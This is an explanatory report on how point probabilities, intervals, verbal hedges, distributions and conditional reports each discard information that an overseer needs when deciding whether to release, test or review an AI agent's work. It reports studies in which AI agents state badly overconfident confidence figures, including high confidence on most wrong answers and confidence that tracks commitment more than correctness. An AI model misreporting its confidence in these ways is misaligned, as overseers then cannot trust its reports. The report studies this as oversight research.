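# What fixed uncertainty reporting formats discard when overseers query AI systems

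## What does an overseer need from an AI's report of its uncertainty?

Uncertainty reporting means indicating how likely an answer is to be wrong, as weather forecasters and doctors do. It now matters in practice for AI systems because they write software and operate tools with little supervision, and someone has to decide which of their outputs to use. In this report, an overseer is the person or program that questions an AI system and decides what to allow, check or stop. The overseer sends a query, such as "Will this change break the service?", and the system answers in a report format, the fixed form in which it must state its uncertainty. The overseer usually sees only the uncertainty that fits into this form.

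If an organisation had good estimates of whether AI-written software patches were correct, it could accept the promising ones automatically and send the doubtful ones to human reviewers. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had AI agents attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software problems that typically require edits to several files. They then asked a second agent, running on the same model, how likely the finished patch was to be correct. The estimates were much too high, averaging 73% for GPT-5.2-Codex, whose true success rate was 35%, and 77% for Gemini 3 Pro, whose true success rate was 22%. Better training might correct such estimates, but even a correct number can omit something the overseer needs, and training can't fix that if the format has no room for it.

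### One belief in five formats

Suppose an AI agent has written a change to a web service, and the overseer must decide whether to release it. The agent cannot see which version of a library the server runs. It assigns a 20% chance to the server running a new version, in which case the change would have a 40% chance of breaking the service. Otherwise the change cannot break anything. The overall chance of a break is therefore 0.2 × 0.4 = 8%. This is the release example. The agent could report its belief in any of five formats.

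| Format | Sample answer to "Will this change break the service?" |
|---|---|
| Point probability | "There is an 8% chance that it will." |
| Interval or set | "The chance is between 0% and 40%." |
| Verbal hedge | "That is unlikely." |
| Full distribution | "There is an 80% chance that the right probability is 0%, and a 20% chance that it is 40%." |
| Conditional report | "If the server runs the new library version, which is 20% likely, the change breaks the service with probability 40%; otherwise it cannot." |

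A point probability is a single number for how likely a statement is to be true. A prediction interval is a range that should contain an unknown quantity with a stated probability, such as "between 2 and 9 minutes of downtime, with 90% probability". A prediction set is a list of possible answers that should include the right one with a stated probability. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, doubt that such a list gives a reader enough information to make a choice. The sample answer in the table is a probability range, also called an imprecise forecast, which gives a lower and an upper bound on a probability.

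A verbal hedge is a word or phrase, such as "likely" or "I think", that signals uncertainty without a number. A full distribution can be either an outcome distribution or a second-order distribution. An outcome distribution gives a probability for every possible outcome, which for a yes-or-no question adds nothing to the point probability (8% for a break, 92% for none). The table therefore shows a second-order distribution, which is a distribution over what the right probability is. A conditional report names an open question and gives the probability of each answer, along with the probability of the outcome given that answer. An open question is a crux if its answer would change the conclusion. In the release example, the crux is the library version.

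Most formats produce the same report for many different beliefs. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, describe this problem in AI systems with several components. An agent that was nearly undecided between two tools can issue the same tool call as one that was sure of its choice, and the next component cannot tell the two cases apart. They argue that adding a confidence score helps only partly, because a score can mark the call as risky without showing why or which remedy would fit.

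### Calibrated and faithful

Calibration is one of two easily confused standards for judging stated confidence. A system is calibrated if its claims are true as often as its stated confidence implies, so about 80% of the claims it gives 80% confidence are true. Formally, Pr(Y = 1 | c = p) = p for every p that the system uses, where Y = 1 when a claim is correct and c is the stated confidence.

A forecast can be calibrated even if it never changes, as Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. If 8% of all changes break something, a system that answers "8%" every time, without opening the code, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the overseer tell dangerous changes from harmless ones. Calibration is still useful. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, shows that a decision maker who sees only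 calibrated forecasts can do no better, on average, than to take them at face value.

A report is faithful if it matches the system's internal uncertainty, whether or not that uncertainty is well founded. If a system is internally 95% sure of a false claim and answers "95%", its report is faithful. If its developers then make it subtract 20 points from every figure because they know it is overconfident, its reports may be calibrated, but they are no longer faithful.

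To measure faithfulness, or how well a model's wording matches its confidence, researchers need to express that confidence as a number. *MetaFaith* (2025) splits a response into separate assertions and scores each one twice between 0 and 1, for how decisive the wording sounds and for how confident the model is. Faithfulness is one minus the average gap between the two scores. According to *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026), a model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence gets about 0.5, so 0.6 is a poor result. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) defines confidence by resampling. For example, if the model answers the same question ten times and seven of the answers do not contradict the assertion, its confidence in the assertion is estimated at 0.7.

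Internal confidence can be defined in other ways, which give different results. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, estimated it from hidden states, from the probabilities of individual words or word fragments, and from resampling. For the model QwQ-32B on HLE, a benchmark of expert-level questions, the three averages were 0.82, 0.61 and 0.70. Only 11% of the model's final answers were right, but the averages are taken over reasoning steps, so the gap between them and 11% doesn't cleanly measure miscalibration. The differences among the three averages are harder to dismiss because all three describe the same texts. Gani and colleagues suggest that a model may have no single uncertainty signal for its words to match.

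Talking about what an AI "believes" is therefore an idealisation. The release example assumes that the AI has one consistent set of calibrated probabilities, so any later error comes from the format or from how someone uses it. Whether a faithful report also earns the best grade depends on whether the forecasts are graded with a proper scoring rule, under which stating one's true belief gives the best expected grade.

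### Missing knowledge and chance

The 8% in the release example has two sources. One is chance, which the technical literature calls aleatoric uncertainty. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) illustrates it with a fair coin, where no extra context or training data would allow a better forecast of heads than 50%. The 40% chance of a break under the new version represents this kind of uncertainty, such as whether two requests happen to arrive at the same moment. The other source is missing knowledge, or epistemic uncertainty. The server's library version is already fixed, but the agent doesn't know which version it is.

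We can calculate how much of the uncertainty comes from each. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin flip has one bit. Lin and colleagues give the standard identity, in which total entropy equals the average entropy that would remain after learning some unknown, plus the information that the unknown carries about the outcome. Their unknown is the model's parameters. If we use the library version instead, the release example gives 0.40 = 0.19 + 0.21 bits, so looking up the version would remove about half of the uncertainty on average.

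Overseers should care about the split because the remedies differ. An ambiguous request is a reason to ask what the user meant, as Lin and colleagues note, while a missing fact is a reason to look it up or defer to someone who knows. An overseer who sees only a single number that merges the two cannot tell which response is right. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) makes the same case for robots: a robot should ask when it cannot tell which object an instruction refers to, and look when it is unsure whether its last action worked.

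The distinction between the two sources is less firm than the coin example suggests. What counts as irreducible depends on the definitions and the class of models considered, an objection that *Position* (2025) develops for language-model agents. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, goes further and proves that reducibility depends on which observations someone can collect. In his construction, all the training data come from one region, where the labels are coin flips, and the question concerns another region, where a hidden bit determines the label. A million more observations from the first region would leave the uncertainty unchanged, but a single observation from the second would remove it. An overseer therefore needs to know which evidence would help, not just that more evidence would.

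### What it means for a format to lose information

All but the richest formats discard some information, and much of it may not matter. Discarded information matters only if the overseer would have acted differently with it. Hullman and colleagues set out the usual framework for decisions like this: an unknown state of the world, a list of available actions, a loss for each combination of action and state, and a signal that the decision maker sees before acting. An ideal reader knows how signals relate to states and picks the action with the lowest expected loss given the signal.

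Hullman and colleagues give two reasons to judge decisions by expected loss rather than by counting how many turned out well. First, a doctor who reads a skin image as melanoma, because that is the most likely diagnosis given the image's features, has reasoned correctly even if the patient turns out to have psoriasis. Second, a missed melanoma does far more harm than an unnecessary follow-up, so it can be right to act on the less likely diagnosis.

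In the release example, releasing a change that breaks the service incurs a loss of 100. Human review incurs a loss of 10 and catches any fault. If these are the only two actions, the overseer should release when the chance of a break is below 10% and review when it is above, so the overseer only needs to know whether the AI puts that chance above or below 10%.

A format loses nothing for a given decision if the best action given the report is always the best action given the AI's full belief. Information that would change the best action is decision-relevant. A very crude format that allowed only the answers "below 10%" and "above 10%" would lose nothing for this overseer. It would not be enough for an overseer whose reviews cost 3, who needs to know whether the chance is above 3%.

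Losses of information also have a size. The measure goes back to Howard (1966) and to Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), whom *The value of conceptual knowledge* (2025) credits with defining the value of information as a difference in expected payoffs. In terms of losses it reads:

value of a report = expected loss of the best action without the report − expected loss of the best action with it

Suppose half of an agent's changes have a 4% chance of breaking the service and the other half have a 30% chance. A break costs 100 and a review costs 10. Without a report, the overseer knows only the average chance, 17%. Releasing a change would have an expected cost of 17, so the overseer reviews everything, at a cost of 10 per change. With a point probability for each change, the overseer releases the 4% changes and reviews the others, which lowers the average cost to (4 + 10) / 2 = 7. The report is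 therefore worth 3 per change. A report that says only whether the chance is below 10% is also worth 3, because it leads to the same decisions. A system that answers "17%" every time is calibrated, but its reports are worth nothing because the overseer would still review everything. If a review cost 2 instead of 10, the point probabilities would also be worth nothing, because the overseer would review even the 4% changes.

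### Why a coarser report is never worth more

For an ideal reader, a simple report is never more useful than a detailed one if the simple report is a coarser version of the detailed one. It is coarser if someone could produce it from the detailed report by rounding, merging categories or adding noise, without any further information about the world.

Börgers (2023), in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*, writes this with matrices. Let P hold the probability of each detailed report in each state of the world, and Q the same for the simple reports. Q is a garbled version of P if there is a matrix M, the same in every state, with PM = Q. Each row of M gives the probabilities of turning one detailed report into each simple report. Garbling never helps because a reader who has the detailed report can apply M herself and then do whatever the reader of the simple report would have done. Her expected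 loss is then the same as his, and she may do better by using the detail that M destroys.

Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved that garbling never helps. He also proved the converse for two possible states, that whenever one source of information is at least as good as another for every decision, the second must be a garbled version of the first. He left open whether this holds in general. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, removed a restriction to experiments with finitely many outcomes. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states the theorem for every Bayesian decision maker, whatever their prior beliefs and losses.

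The result gives a partial ranking of the formats. A reader can multiply the 20% and 40% in the sample conditional report to get the point probability of 8%, but can't recover those two figures from the 8% alone. So the point probability cannot be worth more to an ideal reader than the conditional report, though it may be worth the same, just as "below 10%" was worth the same as an exact figure. Some formats cannot be ranked against each other. For example, a report of whether the chance of a break exceeds 10% is not a coarser version of a report of whether it exceeds 40%, or vice versa. An overseer whose reviews cost 10 would want the 10% cut-off, and one whose reviews cost 40 would want the 40% cut-off.

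This argument depends on the reader being ideal. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) deals with readers who follow a fixed rule, and for some rules more information can hurt. For example, an automated gate might send a change to review whenever any probability in the report exceeds 10%. If the report is just "8%", the gate releases the change, for an expected loss of 0.08 × 100 = 8. The conditional report includes a 40%, which triggers a review and a loss of 10, so the richer report leaves this overseer worse off.

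### The release example in full

Besides releasing or reviewing, the overseer can run compatibility tests. Each test costs 2, and one of them shows whether the server runs the new library version. There are at least six tests, so running them all would cost more than a review. Hullman and colleagues treat gathering evidence in this way, as another action with its own cost.

Having tests available also changes what the overseer has to know. Simeone shows that a decision maker who minimises expected loss needs only the probabilities of the possible states from the evidence. But the states must include everything the loss depends on. When the choice was between release and review, they only had to distinguish a break from no break. With tests available, they must also include the library version, because it determines the test result and what the overseer should do next.

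Now suppose that the overseer knew everything the AI believes, including which test concerns the library.

| Plan | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Release at once | 0.08 × 100 = 8 |
| Review at once | 10 |
| Run the library test, then review if the version is new and release if it is not | 2 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 4 |

If the test shows the new version, the chance of a break rises from 8% to 40%. Releasing would then have an expected cost of 40, so the overseer chooses a review, which costs 10. If the test shows the old version, the change cannot break the service, and the overseer releases it at no further cost. Excluding its own cost of 2, the test lowers the expected loss from 8 to 2, so its result is worth 6 by the formula above. A fully informed overseer therefore runs the test and then reviews or releases depending on the result, for a total expected loss of 4.

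## What does a single probability leave out?

For some decisions, a point probability leaves out nothing that matters. Suppose the overseer in the release example has no tests to run, and p is the chance of a break. Releasing without review has an expected loss of 100p and reviewing has a loss of 10, so the AI's belief affects the comparison only through p. The same holds when there are more actions to choose from. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), the expected value of an action f is Σ p(ω) f(ω), summed over the possible states ω of the world. If the only states are "break" and "no break", their probabilities are p and 1 − p, so p and the losses determine the best action.

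Releasing has the same expected loss however the AI arrived at p. One agent may be certain the risk is exactly 8%, and another may get 8% by averaging over the two library versions. A calibrated probability is therefore enough when the event is well defined, the actions are fixed, the loss depends only on whether the event happens, and the overseer can't learn more before deciding.

Some philosophers go further and hold that a rational belief has to be a single number. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, argues that an agent with only a range of probabilities may turn down two bets in a row that together would have guaranteed a profit. Even if he is right about how an agent should hold its beliefs, a point probability gives an overseer only one of them. An AI with perfectly sharp beliefs still has separate probabilities for the break, the library version and each test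 result.

### Evidence that could still arrive

Once the overseer can run tests, "8%" is no longer enough to choose the best action. It is below the 10% cut-off, so the overseer releases the change, for an expected loss of 8. The plan built around the library test has an expected loss of only 4, but the overseer doesn't know which of the six tests concerns the library. Trying them in random order would raise the expected loss to 9, because finding the right one takes 3.5 tests on average, at 2 each, and the review or release that follows adds another 2 on average.

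Now imagine a second agent, which knows that the server runs the old version. Its change breaks the service in 8% of deployments because two requests sometimes arrive at the same moment. No test can improve on that figure, so the overseer should release the change at once. But both agents report only "8%", which leaves out the crux, the library version, so the overseer has to treat them alike. Releasing both changes loses 4 more than necessary on the first agent's change, while running the library test on both wastes 2 on the second's.

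*Trust the Evidence* (Molinari, 2023) discusses a theorem of I. J. Good that explains why rational agents value evidence. Free evidence never raises the expected loss of an agent with precise probabilities, and it lowers that loss if some possible result would change the agent's action. When evidence isn't free, an agent deciding whether to gather it must also know how likely each result is and how it would change the probability, and the current probability doesn't include either.

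In 1921, John Maynard Keynes distinguished the probability that a body of evidence supports from the weight of that evidence, which is roughly how much of it there is. The philosopher Brian Skyrms later used the word resilience for how well a probability holds up as new evidence comes in. Both can change while the probability stays the same. For example, someone who has never tossed a coin may give heads a probability of 50%, and still give it 50% after a million tosses, half of them heads. Karl Popper called this the paradox of ideal evidence.

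Resilience can change what an overseer should do. Suppose one agent bases its 8% on 25 similar changes, of which 2 broke the service, and another bases its 8% on 250, of which 20 did. The overseer can wait to see how one more similar change turns out. If that change breaks the service, the first agent's estimate rises to 3/26, or 11.5%, which makes a review the better choice. The second agent's estimate rises only to 21/251, or 8.4%, and releasing is still the better choice. Waiting is worth about 0.08 × (11.5 − 10) = 0.12 with the first agent and nothing with the second, because no single result could change that decision.

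Adding a figure for resilience would help, but how resilient an estimate is depends on which evidence comes in. In the release example, the library test moves the 8% to either 0% or 40%, and the other tests don't move it at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also points out that evidence can be balanced because there is too little of it or because different pieces conflict. An overseer might collect more evidence in the first case and check which piece is wrong in the second.

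### Many reports at once

Overseers of AI agents rarely judge one action in isolation. Suppose an agent plans 100 actions and estimates that each has a 1% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one action fails is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If all the actions depend on one thing, such as a password that may have expired, they succeed or fail together, and that chance is only 1%.

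| | Independent failures | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 63% | 1% |
| Chance of more than five failures | 0.05% | 1% |

If each failure does the same harm regardless of the others, the overseer needs only the individual probabilities, because the expected number of failures is the same whether they are independent or share a cause. Dependence matters when losses don't add up this way. If one failure ruins the whole job, ruin is 63 times as likely with independent failures as with a shared cause. If staff can repair five failures but a sixth brings the service down, an outage is about 19 times as likely with a shared cause. An automated gate that approves any action with a risk below 2% would approve all 100 actions in both cases.

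The same problem arises when researchers grade a batch of forecasts. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and state a probability for each. After the researchers removed 13 unsuitable entries, the probabilities for the other 87 implied about 54 solutions, but the model found 9. If the outcomes were independent, the stated probabilities would imply a chance of about 10⁻²⁴ of finding so few. But some of the problems were linked. One line of argument settled two of them, and another settled three. Links within such small groups can't explain a shortfall of 45, but nobody can calculate the true probability of that shortfall from the 87 percentages alone.

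### How bad, and which claim?

The release example gives every break a loss of 100, which could be an average over very different events. For example, nine in ten breaks might be short outages with a loss of 50, and one in ten might destroy customer data, with a loss of 550. If the agent knows that this change touches the customer database, so that any break would destroy data, releasing has an expected loss of 0.08 × 550 = 44 and the overseer should order a review. If only a short outage is possible, the expected loss is 0.08 × 50 = 4 and the overseer should release. An agent that can report only the chance of a break reports 8% in both cases. The overseer could ask for a separate probability for each kind of break, but would have to know the kinds in advance.

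A single probability can also leave it unclear which claims it covers. An agent might write that its change compiles, passes the existing tests and leaves the public interface alone, and add "90% confident". If 90% is the chance that all three claims are true, each is at least 90% likely. If it applies to each claim separately, the chance that all three are true could be anywhere from 70% to 90%, depending on how often the errors occur together. If the errors are independent, it is 0.9³, or about 73%.

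Even a single claim can have two readings. In the study by Khaitan and colleagues, two of the model's answers were correct for the problems as written but did not solve the problems mathematicians had meant, because the wording left out conditions. One problem, for example, allowed a parameter to be zero, which made the equation trivial. The researchers excluded both answers. Similarly, an overseer can misunderstand "60% likely to succeed" if the overseer and the AI define success differently.

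### Are the percentages any good?

All of this assumed that the AI's number was calibrated. Early studies had mixed results on whether language models can state calibrated numbers. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had models express confidence in figures such as "80%" and also measured it through the probability of words such as "True". *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* reports that Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that models' stated figures were overconfident and that no single prompting strategy worked well across models.

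Newer models can still be badly overconfident on hard problems. In the conjecture study, the model's stated probability of success averaged 62%, but it solved 10% of the problems. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), was 0.351. Lower scores are better, and answering "50%" every time would have scored 0.25. The model would probably have looked better on a random set of problems, because the study chose problems with high estimates, which are more likely to be overestimates. The estimates were still useful for ranking. The model solved 24% of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or above, and 7% of the rest. An overseer with limited time could use such estimates to decide what to look at first, but not to apply a 10% cut-off.

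Results on ordinary questions are better and vary more between models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with Brier scores of 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score a system would get by guessing among the four options and stating 25% confidence each time. The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so these figures don't measure calibration alone. The direction of the errors is more informative, and it differed between models. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on spatial and word-lookup questions, while Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories of question. An overseer therefore can't correct stated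 percentages by subtracting the same amount from every model's answers.

High confidence is also common among wrong answers. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audited question-answering agents from six labs, including Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In one condition, the agents stated confidence above 80 out of 100 for 120 of their 167 wrong answers, and below 50 for 15. Even a calibrated system gets some answers wrong at 90% confidence, but these agents usually stated 90–100% and were right far less often than that.

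### A few favourite numbers

A model's percentage is less precise than it looks because models use few of the values on the scale. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for a confidence between 0 and 100 on general-knowledge, mathematics and misconception questions. Each model used 15 to 28 different values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100% confidence in 68% of cases and was right in 79% of those. GPT-5.2 reported 95% most often and was right in 85% of those cases.

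Rounding of this kind could change the decision in the release example. An agent that is 92% sure a change is safe might say "95%", which implies a 5% risk, so the overseer would release the change. It might instead say "90%", which puts the risk exactly at the cut-off between release and review. An overseer with cheaper reviews and a 3% cut-off would get even less help from a system that reports nothing between 95% and 100%.

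Dai and Wang found that models reported confidence better on a scale from 0 to 20 than on one from 0 to 100. They measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, relative to how well the model did on the task. A score of 1 means that confidence reflects all the available information. Every model improved, though GPT-5.2 only went from 0.92 to 0.95. This is consistent with Blackwell's theorem that a coarser report is never worth more, because the theorem compares a report with a rounded version of the same report, whereas a model asked to use a different scale produces a new answer.

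Some of the missing detail is available inside the model. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or word fragment) and then choosing one. If it writes "95%", it may have given "85%" almost as high a probability. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) averages over the digits the model could have written, weighted by their probabilities. For the model Qwen3-32B, the usual method produced at most 12 different values per dataset, while the average produced at least 630. More values don't guarantee more information, but they let an overseer set a cut-off between 90% and 95%.

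### Stated confidence and token probabilities

Researchers can also estimate a model's confidence from the probabilities of the tokens in its answer instead of the percentage it states. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, review this work and conclude that token-based confidence generally separates right from wrong answers better than stated confidence does. They see a difference between what a model represents internally and what it expresses. In small open models, *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found stated confidence 25 to 60 percentage points above token-based confidence on average. Training can reduce such overconfidence. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), it cut the gap between stated confidence and accuracy in Llama-3-8B from 52 points to under 5.

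In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer questions and state their confidence. In a later step, which he had not told them about, they could either show the answer to a user or replace it with "I don't know". He measured how well confidence predicted correctness using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than a coin flip. For the numerical confidence of four non-reasoning models, AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.68. It was higher, by a median of 0.20, when the same confidence numbers were used to predict whether the model would show its answer. Four reasoning models showed the same pattern. If Kumaran is right, an overseer who sees "90%" may learn more about whether the AI will stand by its answer than about whether the answer is true.

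The case for token probabilities is weaker than the review suggests, because the result depends on how researchers measure them. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept the answers and stated confidences of five small open models fixed and changed only the text that came before the answer when they measured its token probability. Token confidence had an average AUROC of 0.57 when the answer followed a bare question and 0.76 when it followed the prompt that had produced it, compared with 0.70 for stated confidence. The change reversed which method looked better in 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. Many commercial systems don't reveal token probabilities, so their overseers have to rely on stated confidence.

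### Do the numbers fit together?

An overseer can test some percentages without knowing the truth by checking whether they agree with one another. The simplest check is whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) asked GPT-5 for the chances that Joe Biden and Donald Trump would win various states in the 2020 US presidential election. They ran 553 sessions of 78 questions and matched each session to a human participant from an earlier study. GPT-5's probabilities for the two candidates in a state added up to almost exactly 100%, whereas the human totals were off by 25 percentage points on average.

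GPT-5 did make other errors. In 19% of its judgments about two events both happening, it rated the combination as more likely than one of the events alone, which is impossible. In 19% of its judgments about either event happening, it made the reverse error, rating "A or B" as less likely than one of the events alone. Humans made each kind of error in nearly 60% of cases. The set-up may partly explain GPT-5's perfect sums. It could see its last seven answers, and the six questions about single states came first, so it could subtract its figure for Biden from 100 to get the one for Trump.

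*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) removed that help by putting every question to seven newer models in a separate call. The models still passed nearly all the simple checks, including whether probabilities added up to one. The paper's main test was harder and resembles the release example. An overseer could ask an agent for the chance that the server runs the new library version, the chance of a break under each version, and the overall chance of a break. If the agent answers 20% for the new version, 40% for a break under it and 0% for a break under the old one, the overall chance should be 8%. In Potash's version, the models had to infer the hidden fact, such as which of three faults a machine had, from a short set of records.

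GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 came within 2 percentage points of their own calculations on average. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies that persisted when Potash reworded the questions. The largest problems arose when a claim combined several sub-claims. Haiku's persistent inconsistency was 0.35 on the log-odds scale, where the log-odds of p are ln(p / (1 − p)). An upward error of that size would turn 8% into 11% and change the decision from release to review.

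For every model, Potash found larger errors where the answers disagreed more, so an overseer could use disagreement as a warning sign. Agreement is weaker evidence. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) describes a system that, in every case, gives a probability of 1/3 that each of three possible labels is right and 2/3 that it is wrong. Its answers pass every consistency check in the study, but an overseer learns nothing from them.

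## What do intervals and answer sets add, and what do they leave out?

A point probability answers a yes-or-no question, but overseers also ask about amounts and about which of several possibilities is true. An agent can answer with a prediction interval, such as 2 to 9 minutes of downtime, or a prediction set, such as "the database or the library" as the cause of an outage. A probability range such as "0% to 40%" looks like a prediction interval but describes a probability instead of an outcome.

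The difference matters when someone checks the reports. If an agent gives a hundred 90% intervals, about ninety of them should contain the true value. The share that do is called coverage, and the same measure applies to prediction sets. Nobody can check a probability range this way, because the service either breaks or doesn't, and neither result lies inside or outside "0% to 40%".

An interval gives the overseer an idea of how large an effect might be, but leaves out how far the effect could fall outside that range. Suppose two changes each have a downtime interval of 2 to 9 minutes and a 10% chance of exceeding it. Outages longer than 9 minutes add 1 minute to the expected downtime if they last about 10 minutes, but 60 minutes if they last about 10 hours.

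Prediction sets are most useful when there are many possible answers, and they are crude for yes-or-no questions. In the release example, a 90% set can contain just "no break", which is 92% likely. A 95% set has to contain both "break" and "no break", so the overseer can't tell from it which is more likely.

### How conformal prediction builds a set

If a model lists its most likely answers until their probabilities add up to 80%, poor probabilities will produce poor sets. Conformal prediction methods instead use past cases with known answers to decide how long the list should be. Hullman and colleagues describe a common version, split conformal prediction. Suppose an agent assigns each outage to one of four components, and the overseer wants sets that include the true cause 80% of the time.

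1. Collect past outages with known causes that played no part in training the model. Here there are nine.
2. Score each one as 1 minus the probability that the agent gave to the true cause. In order, the scores are 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.45, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.90.
3. Choose a threshold. With n past cases and an allowed miss rate of α, it is the k-th smallest score, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. Here k = 0.8 × 10 = 8, and the eighth score is 0.70.
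4. For a new outage, list every component whose score would be 0.70 or less, which means every component with a probability of at least 30%.

If the agent assigns 50% to the database, 35% to the library, 10% to the network and 5% to the disk, the set contains the database and the library. If it assigns 90% to the database, the set contains only the database.

The method works because, if the new outage is like the old ones, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the ten scores. So there is an 80% chance that it is among the lowest eight, in which case the true cause is in the set. This holds even if the agent's probabilities are bad, although the sets will then be longer. With too few past cases, the sets become useless. A 95% set would need a tenth past score as its cutoff, but there are only nine, so the method would have to list all four components every time.

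Exchangeability requires that the new case be like the old ones, in the sense that the order of the cases carries no information. This requirement can fail if the agent starts working on a different kind of system. Some newer methods give more weight to the relevant past cases or adjust the threshold as results come in.

### A guarantee about the average case

The 80% is an average over all outages. Suppose 10% of them follow a database migration and the rest are routine. The sets could include the true cause for 85% of routine outages but only 35% of migration outages and still average 80% (0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 35%). An overseer dealing with a migration outage would then have an "80%" set that usually omits the true cause.

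Hullman and colleagues found that applied papers sometimes mistakenly describe such sets as "personalized" or "individualized" measures of uncertainty. No method can guarantee coverage for every individual case without assumptions about the data. Guaranteeing coverage for groups chosen in advance, such as migration outages, is possible but takes more data.

The guarantee is also an average over the different sets of past cases that the overseer might have collected. With nine past cases, the long-run coverage of the resulting sets has a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points around 80%. With 900, the standard deviation is a little over 1 point.

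### Is a set enough to act on?

Coverage doesn't determine what the overseer should do. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) shows how to choose an action for people who want a high-probability guarantee, such as "in at least 80% of cases, the loss will be no more than 10". In finance, the lowest loss limit that holds with a given probability is called the value at risk.

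They prove that an overseer who knows only the set and its coverage should choose the action whose worst outcome within the set is least bad, provided the allowed miss rate is below 50%. They also prove that if the set is well designed, this rule gives as good a guarantee as an overseer could get from the full probabilities. Simeone gives a short proof of the second result for a single case. The proof starts with the action that has the best guarantee under the full probabilities, and the set contains every outcome in which that action meets its guarantee. This set has the required coverage by construction, and applying the worst-case rule to it gives a guarantee at least as good.

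The phrase "well designed" is important. Suppose a change has a 70% chance of causing no problem, an 18% chance of causing an outage and a 12% chance of causing a slow page. Releasing it leads to a loss of 0, 100 or 5 respectively, and a review leads to a loss of 10 in every case. Two sets reach 80% coverage without listing all three outcomes.

| Set | Coverage | Worst loss from releasing | Loss from reviewing | Choice |
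|---|---|---|---|---|
| No problem, outage | 88% | 100 | 10 | Review |
| No problem, slow page | 82% | 5 | 10 | Release |

The first set contains the two most likely outcomes, so a standard method would aim for it. But the second guarantees this overseer a loss of at most 5 instead of 10. Building the second set requires knowing the overseer's losses and chosen risk level, and an AI that knows both could simply recommend an action.

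The example also shows why an overseer might not want this kind of guarantee. Releasing the change has an expected loss of 0.18 × 100 + 0.12 × 5 = 18.6, almost twice the loss of 10 from reviewing it. As Simeone points out, the guarantee limits how often large losses occur but not how large they are. An overseer who cares about severity could instead compare the average loss in the worst 20% of cases, which is 90.5 for releasing and 10 for reviewing.

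Hullman and colleagues accept the result of Kiyani and colleagues and think that worst-case reasoning may suit some medical decisions. But they object that an overseer who instead wants to minimise expected loss has no single best way to use a set, because it doesn't indicate which of its members are likelier.

Two readers can draw different probabilities from the same answer set. In one example, three possible states, A, B and C, usually occur 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 of the time, and a 95% set contains only B and C. One reader keeps B twice as likely as C, as usual, and gets 63% for B, 32% for C and 5% for A. Another splits the probability evenly between B and C. These readings can lead to different actions. Suppose the states are faults, there is time to repair only one, and leaving B unrepaired causes a loss of 60 while leaving C unrepaired causes a loss of 100. The first reader should repair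 B and the second should repair C. The set doesn't show which reader is right. A reader with a long record of what turned out to be true whenever this set appeared could work out the real probabilities, but few overseers will have one.

I think the two positions are compatible, because they concern different aims.

An overseer who wants a loss limit that holds in most cases can use the theorem to decide what to do. The objection still applies to an overseer who wants the lowest average loss, but even they can use a set as a shortlist. When a task has a thousand possible labels, checking them all may take more effort than a right answer is worth, so the overseer can start with the labels in the set.

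Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, offer a rule for overseers who care about expected loss but have only a set. They assume the worst probabilities that are consistent with its coverage, which gives

worst expected loss = worst loss inside the set + α × (extra loss outside the set, if any)

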